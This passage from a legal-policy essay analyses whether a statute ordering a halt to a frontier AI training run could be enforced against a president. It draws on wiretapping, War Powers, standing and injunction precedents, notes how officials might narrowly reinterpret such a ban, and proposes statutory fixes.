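The White Paper made the override claim only as a fallback, arguing that if a court could not reconcile the two statutes, FISA would be "unconstitutional as applied to this narrow context". Vladeck considers the paper the most substantial defence of the claim up to 2007. Bush had relied on the claim explicitly only in a document he expected to stay secret.

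Gonzales, by then attorney general, himself weakened the argument from the 2001 authorisation. He told reporters that the administration had discussed amending FISA with members of Congress, who said this would be difficult. The administration would seem to have had little reason to discuss an amendment if Congress had already authorised the programme in 2001.

The courts never settled the question. In August 2006 a federal judge in Detroit, Anna Diggs Taylor, held the wiretapping illegal in a case brought by journalists, lawyers and scholars. An appeals court threw the case out in 2007 because the plaintiffs could not prove that the NSA had listened to them. They therefore lacked standing, the right to sue, which requires a concrete injury. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. An Islamic charity got further because the government had accidentally sent it a classified document about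 surveillance of the charity. It won in 2010, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 2012, holding that the government had not consented to be sued for damages.

The Bush administration moved its warrantless wiretapping under FISA court orders in January 2007, and Bush let his last authorisation expire on 1 February. Congress passed a temporary law that August and the FISA Amendments Act in July 2008. According to the Offices of the Inspectors General, the 2008 law gave the government broader power to intercept international communications than Bush had claimed for the wiretapping he acknowledged. It also protected phone companies from lawsuits over their help with the wiretapping.

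But in the 2008 Act, Congress ruled out the White Paper's statutory argument for the future. Only another statute that expressly authorises surveillance can now add an exception to FISA, so a general vote for war no longer qualifies. The strong draft of the stop statute also requires express authorisation for any exception.

### Five prisoners for one soldier

The second case was a one-day operation under a Democratic president. On 31 May 2014 the Defense Department sent five Taliban prisoners from Guantánamo Bay to Qatar in exchange for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl, whom the Taliban had held since 2009. The annual defence act required the Secretary of Defense to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before any such transfer, and the appropriations act barred spending on transfers that did not follow that rule. The committees received written notice two days after the transfer.

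President Barack Obama had prepared for this in a signing statement, a written comment that a president issues on signing a bill. In December 2013 he signed the defence act but wrote that the transfer rules would, "in certain circumstances", violate the separation of powers. Signing statements do not change the law, but presidents use them to warn Congress of parts they consider unconstitutional, tell officials how to read a provision, and give their lawyers something to cite later. A president who inherits a stop statute, or whose veto of one is overridden, cannot issue a signing statement because he did not sign the bill.

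The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, asked the department to justify the transfer. Blackman (2014), in *DOD Response to GAO Concerning Legality of Berdahl Swap*, quotes the reply at length. The department first argued that the transfer was lawful even if failing to give notice was not, because Congress had specified no consequence for that failure. Its lawyers then suggested that the rule might not cover an urgent exchange to save a soldier's life, because Congress had not clearly said so. They only then argued that the rule was unconstitutional as applied to this transfer, while accepting that Congress generally had the power to enact it.

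GAO's *Department of Defense—Compliance with Statutory Notification Requirement* (2014) found the statute's text clear and rejected the first argument because it would have made the notice rule meaningless. The department had spent $988,400 that was not legally available, which also violated the Antideficiency Act. The GAO declined to decide whether the notice rule was constitutional. Its opinion did not have the force of law, as the Miami Herald noted, and prosecutors charged no one. The Act's criminal penalties look like a strong deterrent to an official in case B, but the Justice Department decides whether to use them.

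Obama had a stronger case on the facts than a president defending a training run would have. Giving Congress a month's notice could have wrecked a negotiation over one man's life, but telling Congress about a training run would rarely cause it to fail.

### Sixty days of hostilities

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto in 1973. It requires a president who sends forces into "hostilities" without Congress's approval to report this within 48 hours and to end their involvement within 60 days of the report, or 90 if the forces need the time to withdraw safely. The limit applies without anyone having to issue an order. The Office of Legal Counsel accepted in 1980 that Congress could impose this limit.

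The War Powers Resolution does not define "hostilities". The House committee that drafted the Resolution meant the word to cover even a tense confrontation in which nobody had fired. In 1975 the State Department told Congress that it took the word to mean a situation in which units were "actively engaged in exchanges of fire". Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026), a critical history of the 60-day limit, traces the narrower reading through several administrations.

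The best-known use came in 2011, when American forces joined the NATO bombing of Libya. American drones were still firing missiles when the 60th day passed. The Office of Legal Counsel believed the Resolution applied, but Obama preferred the view of other lawyers, including Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser. They argued that the operation no longer amounted to hostilities because the mission was limited, American forces faced little danger, escalation was unlikely and the weapons used were modest. Koh told the Senate that the administration was not challenging the Resolution's constitutionality. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee rejected his reading, but the campaign continued until Libya's government fell.

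President Trump's administration took the argument about danger further. In September 2025 it began destroying boats in the Caribbean that it said were carrying drugs, and it reported the first strike to Congress under the Resolution. In November an official told *The Washington Post* that the strikes were not hostilities because the boats' crews could not reach the Americans firing at them. On that theory, the Resolution would not limit how long a president could bomb people who are unable to shoot back.

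The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, and the 60 days ended on 1 May. That day Trump wrote to Congress that the hostilities "have terminated", because he had ordered a ceasefire on 7 April. The navy was still blockading Iranian ports, and on 19 April a destroyer had fired on and disabled a ship, which marines then seized. Just Security notes that Trump had suggested earlier on 1 May that the Resolution was unconstitutional, but he did not make that argument in the letter. American aircraft struck an Iranian port and a coastal city on 7 May. An official told Axios that the strikes did not restart the war (*Trump upends Democrats' strategy on Iran war powers*, 2026).

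In June, by contrast, government inspectors general acknowledged that the conflict had lasted more than 60 days when they opened a review required by law, according to *Government watchdogs to review Iran war* (Gardenswartz and Bull, 2026).

Both houses of Congress also voted for a resolution calling for an end to military action that Congress had not authorised, the House by 215 to 208 and the Senate, on 23 June, by 50 to 48 (Roll Call's *Senate joins House in calling for stop to US war on Iran* (2026)). It was a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president, and since *Chadha* most lawyers have considered such resolutions nonbinding. A binding resolution goes to the president, who can veto it, as Trump did in 2019 with a measure to end American involvement in the war in Yemen.

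Fighting resumed on 7 July. In his letter of 10 July, Trump reported this as a new start, which in the administration's view started another 60-day period, according to The Straits Times' *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (2026). President Reagan did the same in 1987 and 1988, reporting each clash as a separate event while the navy fought Iran in the Persian Gulf for months. Presidents Obama and Biden also filed series of reports for what critics regarded as continuous campaigns.

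### Why lawyers prefer to argue about the statute's wording

In these disputes, administrations usually said in public that the statute did not apply. Those defending the Libya campaign, the boat strikes and the letter of 1 May never formally claimed that the president could override the statute. Bush's lawyers in 2006 and Obama's in 2014 made that claim as a last resort. Only the secret authorisation of March 2004 relied mainly on it, and Bush changed course in less than a week.

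A president takes less political and legal risk by reading a statute narrowly than by claiming that his war powers override it, and a narrow reading needs only one ambiguous word. Officials find it easier to follow him, and members of his party find it harder to vote against him, if he says that he is obeying the law. He also avoids risking a defeat in court over his war powers that would bind later presidents.

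Such readings get much of their force from the Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions normally bind executive agencies and largely protect the officials who follow them. By custom several of the office's lawyers review each opinion, but nobody argues the other side as an opponent would in court, and the president appoints the head of the office. The president can also follow other advice instead, as happened over Libya, though presidents rarely do so openly.

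The office has its own doctrine on statutes it considers unconstitutional. In a 1994 opinion Walter Dellinger, then its head, advised that a president should generally presume statutes valid. But if the president believes a statute unconstitutionally limits his own powers, he may decline to follow it unless he is convinced the Supreme Court would disagree. A president facing a training ban would have little trouble meeting that standard, because the Court has never ruled on such a ban.

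Secrecy keeps the legal reading from being tested. Yoo's errors went uncorrected for two years because so few lawyers knew of the surveillance programme. The public waited much longer to see his reasoning. The National Security Archive, a research group, was still suing for the legal opinions in July 2009, according to its *National Security Inspectors General Release Critique of Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009).

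### When the limits held

These cases are famous partly because they are unusual, so a list of them makes presidents look less law-abiding than they are. Even while Bush's programme was running, the government asked the FISA court for more than a thousand surveillance orders a year. The Defense Department had given the required notice before earlier transfers from Guantánamo. Reagan and the elder Bush obeyed weapons limits that they disliked.

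The events of 2004 also show that officials can restrain a president who has already signed the order. Comey, Goldsmith and Mueller were Republican appointees willing to resign over a programme they believed was saving lives. Mueller told Bush that a presidential order alone could not make the FBI's work lawful. But their leverage was political, because Bush was running for re-election and could not easily explain losing the leaders of the Justice Department and the FBI together. A second-term president might accept the resignations, and he could appoint people from the start who would not resign.

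### How a training ban could be read away

The example statute bans any "training run larger than the size fixed in this Act" but does not define a training run. In case B, the Defense Department might be halfway through a run when the Director issues the certificate. Its lawyers could treat the last saved copy as an existing model, which the Act lets the forces keep, and call further work on it "fine-tuning". They could also count each week's work as a separate run below the size limit, much as Reagan counted each clash in the Gulf as a separate event.

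The term "evaluation" would be even more useful to the department. Engineers evaluate a model by setting it tasks and scoring its answers. They can also train a model by having it attempt huge numbers of tasks and then adjusting it towards the answers that scored well. Producing the answers can take far more computing than the adjustment. The department could call producing and scoring the answers "evaluation" and count only the adjustment as training.

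Congress could define training as any process that changes a model's weights, and count all the computing used to make the model toward the limit, including earlier runs and the production of its training data. But with a definition that broad and a low enough limit, the law would need the exemption for battlefield updates, and lawyers would then try to fit the larger project into it.

The Bergdahl exchange suggests another fix to the example statute. The statute lists no penalty, and a lawyer could argue that it bans the training run but not the use of the resulting model. Congress could add that nobody may use a model trained in violation of the Act, and that no money is available to run it.

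In case A, the company's investors, suppliers and staff would notice if training continued, so it would want written assurance from the attorney general, as the companies helping the NSA did. It might also hope that Congress would forgive it later, as it forgave the phone companies. In cases B and C, the department could keep the project secret by classifying it. A large data centre is hard to hide, but outsiders may struggle to tell whether its chips are training a new model or running an old one.

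Delay favours the president in all three cases. The Justice Department's revolt came 29 months after the surveillance began, and the newspaper report appeared after 50 months. A training run takes weeks or months, so the model might be finished before even a poor legal argument was defeated. Congress would then have to decide what to do with the model. In 2008 it legalised most of what the NSA had been doing.

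## Could anyone get a court to enforce the stop in time?

The steel companies had no trouble getting into court in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), because Truman had taken control of their mills and nobody disputed that they had suffered a loss. In the Supreme Court, the government argued that the companies needed no injunction, since they could claim compensation later. Justice Black replied that earlier cases cast doubt on their right to compensation and that the losses might be impossible to measure.

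Standing to sue in federal court requires an injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would remedy. A president who lets training continue despite a stop statute takes nothing from the developer. In case A, the company gets to finish a valuable product, and in cases B and C, the Defense Department gets its model. A plaintiff also needs a cause of action, a legal rule that entitles someone in that position to sue, and the example statute doesn't provide one.

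### Members of Congress

The Supreme Court has largely barred individual members of Congress from suing as legislators. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), six members challenged the Line Item Veto Act, which let the president cancel single items of spending. Although the Act expressly allowed members to sue, the Court held, seven to two, that the six lacked standing because they had lost political power, not anything that belonged to them personally.

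In the D.C. Circuit case *Campbell v. Clinton* (2000), 31 members of the House argued that the bombing of Yugoslavia had broken the 60-day limit in the War Powers Resolution. Judge Laurence Silberman wrote that members do not automatically have standing to sue when a president allegedly exceeds a statute. He reasoned that Congress could instead forbid the campaign, cut off its funding or impeach the president.

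If a president ignored a law stopping the training, members of Congress could try to sue under a narrow exception for officials who completely nullify a vote. Silberman thought this probably meant treating a failed bill as if it had passed, or the reverse, and ignoring the ban comes close to that. But he limited the exception to legislators with no remedy left, and Congress would still control funding. The Congressional Research Service's *War Powers Litigation Initiated by Members of Congress* covers eight suits by members that reached final rulings, and none produced an order against a president.

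A current case tests whether Congress can get round this by giving each member a personal right. A spending law bars the Department of Homeland Security from using its funds to keep members out of immigration detention centres or to demand advance notice of their visits. The department demanded seven days' notice anyway, and members sued. A district judge found that they probably had standing, and the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the judge's order in *Neguse v. U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement* (2026). Judge Neomi Rao agreed only because the government had not shown serious harm. She wrote that Congress cannot turn its own power to investigate into a right of individual members, and *Raines* supports her view. If she is right, a clause letting any member sue over the training would fail.

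### The House or the Senate

A full chamber has a better chance than individual members, and a majority can vote to sue without facing a veto. But in *Virginia House of Delegates v. Bethune-Hill* (2019), the Supreme Court held that one chamber of a state legislature could not appeal alone to defend an electoral map. The ruling could also limit suits by one house of Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court’s Latest Word on “Legislative Standing”* (2019). The House and Senate could avoid that objection by suing together.

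Courts have been most willing to hear suits in which a chamber asserts a power of its own. In 2020 the D.C. Circuit held that a House committee had standing to enforce a subpoena. *Seven Members of Congress* (Mank 2022) defends such suits but argues that individual members should have only narrow standing. The D.C. Circuit also let the House challenge President Trump's use of military funds for a border wall, because nobody may spend public money unless the House agrees. The Supreme Court vacated the border wall ruling after President Biden stopped the construction. The ruling's reasoning would still help the House in case B if Congress had also banned spending on the training run.

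Case A involves no public money. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Participation in Litigation* (2019) notes that the leading cases do not explain what Congress may do when a president will neither defend nor enforce a law.

### States, competitors and neighbours

In *United States v. Texas* (2023), two states argued that the Biden administration was violating statutes under which it "shall" arrest certain immigrants. Eight justices held that the states lacked standing. Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion relied on the rule that nobody has a legal interest in the prosecution of someone else, though he suggested that states might have standing if the executive branch abandoned enforcement entirely. That rule is a serious obstacle in case A. In case B a state would be challenging the government's own conduct, but it would still need an injury of its own, such as strain on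 its water supply.

State courts offer another route in case A, because they don't have to apply the federal standing rule. California's unfair competition law lets the state's attorney general seek an injunction against an unlawful business practice, including one that breaks a federal law. The company would argue that Congress meant only the federal government to enforce the ban. This route would not work in cases B and C, because state courts cannot give orders to federal officials.

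A rival developer that obeyed the ban and lost customers to one that did not would probably have standing. Its problem would be the lack of a cause of action, which the Supreme Court has rarely been willing to infer since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001). The California law may help too, because it allows suits by businesses that lost money.

People living near the government's data centre might also have standing in cases B and C. In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), neighbours of planned nuclear plants challenged a limit on liability for accidents. The Court held that they had standing partly because the plants would warm the lakes they used, although their legal argument did not concern the warming. Noise from a data centre could give its neighbours standing in the same way. But in *Trump v. Sierra Club* (2019), environmental groups challenged the spending on the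 border wall, and the justices let construction continue because the groups probably had no cause of action. Contractors then built for about 18 months before Biden stopped the work.

### Employees and contractors

Captain Nathan Smith, an Army intelligence officer, sued President Obama in 2016, arguing that the war against Islamic State violated the War Powers Resolution and that fighting in it violated his own oath. A judge dismissed the case, holding that Smith lacked standing because he did not face punishment both for obeying orders and for refusing them, and that his claims raised political questions. An engineer in case B who objects but keeps working would face the same difficulty.

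An engineer fired by the department for refusing to work has a real injury. Federal employment law protects staff who refuse orders that would require them to break the law. But the complaint goes first to officials whom the president can probably now dismiss, and winning would restore the engineer's job but not stop the run.

A contractor reluctant to continue the work may be the best plaintiff in cases B and C. If it continues, it violates the stop statute, and if it stops, the department may accuse it of breaking its contract. A court could resolve that dilemma by declaring the work illegal. But few contractors would want to sue their largest customer, particularly after what happened to Anthropic.

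### People at risk of a catastrophe

Opponents of nuclear testing sued as potential victims. In *Pauling v. McElroy* (1960), the chemist Linus Pauling and 38 others asked the courts to stop tests that might spread radiation. The D.C. Circuit rejected the suit because they shared the feared harm with people generally. It also rejected a later suit, *Pauling v. McNamara* (1964), in which they suggested an injunction that would take effect only if the Soviet Supreme Court issued a similar one.

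Courts no longer turn people away merely because many others face the same injury. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court let a state sue over climate change because rising seas were taking its coast. It is now harder to show that the injury is likely enough. The plaintiffs in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), a surveillance case, lost because they could not show that the harm they feared was "certainly impending", though the Court sometimes accepts a substantial risk of harm.

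A small risk can be enough to sue over if someone can measure it. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit allowed a suit over a chemical that damages the ozone layer, after an expert put the added lifetime risk of skin cancer at about one in 200,000. The environmental group that sued had nearly half a million members, so a few of them would probably develop it. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for one unfinished AI model. The Director's certificate would show that some model had behaved dangerously, but a judge would probably want evidence about this training run.

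### Whom to sue and what a judge may review

Because of *Franklin v. Massachusetts*, nobody can challenge a president's own decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on court review of agency actions. Four justices in that case added that courts should generally not issue injunctions against a president. The steel companies avoided this problem by suing the Secretary of Commerce, and a plaintiff in case B or C could sue the Secretary of Defense. The Act excludes "military authority exercised in the field in time of war", but a data centre in Virginia is probably not "in the field". In case A there may be no official to sue, because the president has only told a company to carry on.

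In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a case about the closure of the Philadelphia naval shipyard, the Supreme Court held that a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution, and that judges cannot review a choice that a statute leaves to his discretion. The president's certificate under the weak draft would therefore be almost impossible to challenge. But a president who invoked his war powers against the example statute would raise a constitutional question, as Truman did.

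Judges may also decline a case because it raises a political question, one that the Constitution assigns to another branch or that judges have no legal standard for answering. Silberman wrote separately in *Campbell* that no one could enforce the 60-day limit, because "hostilities" was too vague for judges to apply. The size limit in the example statute is much easier to apply. When lower courts called the Jerusalem passport dispute a political question, the Supreme Court disagreed in *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), reasoning that judges routinely decide whether statutes are constitutional.

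Secrecy is a bigger obstacle in cases B and C. Under the state secrets privilege, the government can withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), a Guantánamo prisoner whom the CIA had tortured sought testimony from two former CIA contractors about a secret prison in Poland. Journalists and a European court had already identified the site, but the Supreme Court upheld the privilege because official confirmation could itself harm national security. The Defense Department could refuse to confirm how large a training run was, even after a newspaper had published the figure.

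### The illegal act that a court does not stop

Proving that a project is illegal doesn't guarantee an injunction. In *Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo* (1982), the Navy had been dropping bombs into the sea near Vieques, Puerto Rico, without the pollution permit the law required. The Supreme Court held that the judge could let the exercises continue while the Navy applied for one. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the Court lifted restrictions on sonar exercises that could injure whales. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Navy's need to train against enemy submarines outweighed the harm, even if it was irreparable.

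A plaintiff in case B would cite *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill*, the snail darter case, where the Court refused to weigh a dam's value against the law protecting the fish. The Navy at Vieques could comply later by getting a permit, whereas the only way to comply with a training ban is to stop. This is a good argument in peacetime, but in case C it would succeed only if a judge were willing to stop a weapons project during a war.

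The closest precedent is discouraging. In 1971 conservation groups sued to stop Cannikin, a very large underground nuclear test on Amchitka Island in Alaska, arguing that the government had not properly studied its environmental effects. In *The Committee for Nuclear Responsibility, Inc. v. Seaborg* (1971), the D.C. Circuit expressed substantial doubt that the study was adequate, but refused to delay the test because the legal question was too complex to resolve in the few days left and a delay might harm national security. The Supreme Court heard argument on Saturday 6 November and refused an injunction the same day in *Committee for Nuclear Responsibility v. Schlesinger* (1971). Justices Douglas, Brennan and Marshall dissented because they saw a substantial question about the test's legality. The government detonated the bomb that afternoon.

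Courts sometimes stop military experiments. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Preliminary Injunction* (1972) blocked the Pacific Cratering Experiments, a programme of test explosions, because the military had not filed a final environmental statement. The court treated this failure as a violation of the same environmental law at issue in Cannikin.

The Supreme Court has since held, in *Trump v. CASA* (2025), that federal judges probably may not block a policy more broadly than the people suing need. This matters little for a single government project, since halting a training run for one plaintiff halts it for everyone. But in case A, someone harmed by one company could not use their lawsuit to stop four others. A judge may also require the plaintiff to post a bond covering the company's losses if the injunction turns out to be wrong, and few plaintiffs could cover the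 losses from an idle data centre.

### Fifty-five days

The Supreme Court decided *Youngstown* 55 days after the seizure, which is very fast. Judge Pine issued his injunction on 30 April 1952, and the justices accepted the case on 3 May and heard it on 12 and 13 May. Other disputes have taken from 17 days to more than a year.

| Dispute | Began | Supreme Court ruled | Days | Position in the meantime |
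|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure | 8 April 1952 | 2 June 1952 | 55 | The government held the mills |
| Pentagon Papers | 13 June 1971 | 30 June 1971 | 17 | Courts halted publication for about two weeks |
| National Guard in Illinois | 4 October 2025 | 23 December 2025 | 80 | A judge blocked the deployment |
| Emergency tariffs | 4 February 2025 | 20 February 2026 | 381 | The government collected the tariffs |
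| Firing of Rebecca Slaughter | 18 March 2025 | 29 June 2026 | 468 | She was out of office for most of it |

Whether that is shorter than a training run depends on the run. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the time developers spend training the largest language models has multiplied by about 1.4 each year since 2020. It calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer would do better to wait for improved chips and methods. If that trend continues, the largest runs would last seven or eight months at the end of 2026 and reach the nine-month limit around May 2027.

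Some frontier models probably take much less time to train. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic trained most of the models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations each. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, could do 10^26 operations in about 29 days. Anthropic's charts also show unreleased models dated August, September and November 2026.

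In case A, the company is halfway through its training run when the ban begins. If the whole run takes seven and a half months, about 16 weeks remain, and a decision as fast as *Youngstown* would come eight weeks before the run ended. If the run takes 29 days, two weeks remain, and even a ruling as fast as the one in the Pentagon Papers case would come too late. In case B, opponents might not learn of the classified project for months, whereas Truman announced his seizure on national radio.

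A ruling late in the process could still matter. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns from large amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, it then learns to do things such as write code and solve scientific problems. If a court stopped training between these stages, the department would have a model that lacked much of its practical skill.

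Because a final ruling may come too late, the temporary orders are likely to decide the dispute. The plaintiff's best argument for such an order is that a pause is reversible, since the developer can resume from a saved copy, while nobody can undo the creation of a dangerous model. The government would answer that lost time is a serious harm. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks from November 2026, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). In peacetime the plaintiff seems to have the better argument, but in case C a judge might fear that a six-week delay could lead to deaths.

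Once the model exists, the government can ask the court to dismiss the case as moot, meaning nothing is left to decide. It did this in *Campbell* after the bombing ended (Department of Justice, *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition*). A clause banning the use of an illegally trained model would keep the case from becoming moot, because the court could still order the government not to run it.

### Penalties and pardons

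The threat of prison could deter people without any lawsuit, but the example statute sets no criminal penalty. Even if Congress added one, private citizens could not force the Justice Department to bring charges. In *Linda R.S. v. Richard D.* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a mother had no standing to demand the prosecution of her child's father for not paying child support.

Federal prosecutors usually have five years to bring charges, so a company that defied the ban in a president's last year could still be charged during most of his successor's term. The president might have immunity, but the company's executives would not, unless his war powers made the ban invalid.

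The president could use pardons to protect executives who kept training. A president may pardon a federal crime before anyone brings charges, as President Ford did for Nixon in 1974. He cannot pardon future crimes, so executives who kept training after a pardon would need another one. He could avoid issuing repeated pardons by pardoning everyone on his last day in office.

A court order protects against defiance more durably than a criminal statute does. In *Ex parte Grossman* (1925), the Court held that a president may pardon criminal contempt, which punishes past disobedience, but it distinguished civil contempt, which pressures someone to obey. In case A, a judge could fine the company a growing amount each day until it stopped, and a pardon would probably not cancel the fines. In cases B and C, judges would have more trouble collecting fines from a federal department, and the marshals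 who enforce their orders work for the Justice Department.

### What Congress could repair

The AI Kill Switch Act, a U.S. House bill, lets only the company ordered to stop go to court. The company can ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider within 48 hours, and the Secretary has five days to answer. It can also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. Nobody can challenge a decision not to issue an order. The Secretary must report to Congress after issuing an order but not after deciding against one, so Congress would hear less about the decisions it might most want to object to.

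Congress could do much better by giving a right to sue to people with real injuries, including competitors that obeyed the ban and contractors ordered to break it. For case A, it could copy the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a company on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. The Supreme Court accepted standing for such suits in *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. Stevens* (2000). But the Justice Department can usually have them dismissed, and a federal judge in Florida held in 2024 that they violate Article II.

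Congress can more easily make the courts act quickly. It can send a case straight to a three-judge court, with a direct appeal to the Supreme Court, and tell both courts to hear it ahead of other cases. It can also tell judges that they "shall" halt a training run that exceeds the limit, which would leave them less room to weigh military need. It could let judges examine classified evidence in private, though the government might claim that the Constitution protects some secrets even from a judge.

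An automatic pause would help most in case B. Under a 1984 law, an agency must generally suspend a contract when a losing bidder promptly protests to the Government Accountability Office. The Reagan administration considered this unconstitutional and told agencies to ignore it. Ameron, a losing bidder for an Army contract, sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the law in 1986. But an agency can override the pause for urgent reasons, so a stop statute would have to omit that exception or define it narrowly.

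Congress could also require every developer and agency to publish the size of its training runs. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court held that voters had standing to sue for information about a lobbying group's finances that they said a statute required the group to disclose. A member of the public might therefore sue for a missing training report. That suit would produce only the report, but a competitor or contractor could use it as evidence in a suit to stop the run.

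Congress cannot remove every obstacle to enforcement. It cannot let everyone sue merely because the government is breaking the law. The Endangered Species Act allowed "any person" to sue, but in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) the Court still required plaintiffs to show an injury of their own. Congress also cannot take away the president's power to pardon. It could once have tried to bypass the Justice Department with an independent prosecutor, an arrangement the Court upheld in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988). After *Trump v. Slaughter*, however, a new law protecting such a prosecutor from dismissal would probably fail.
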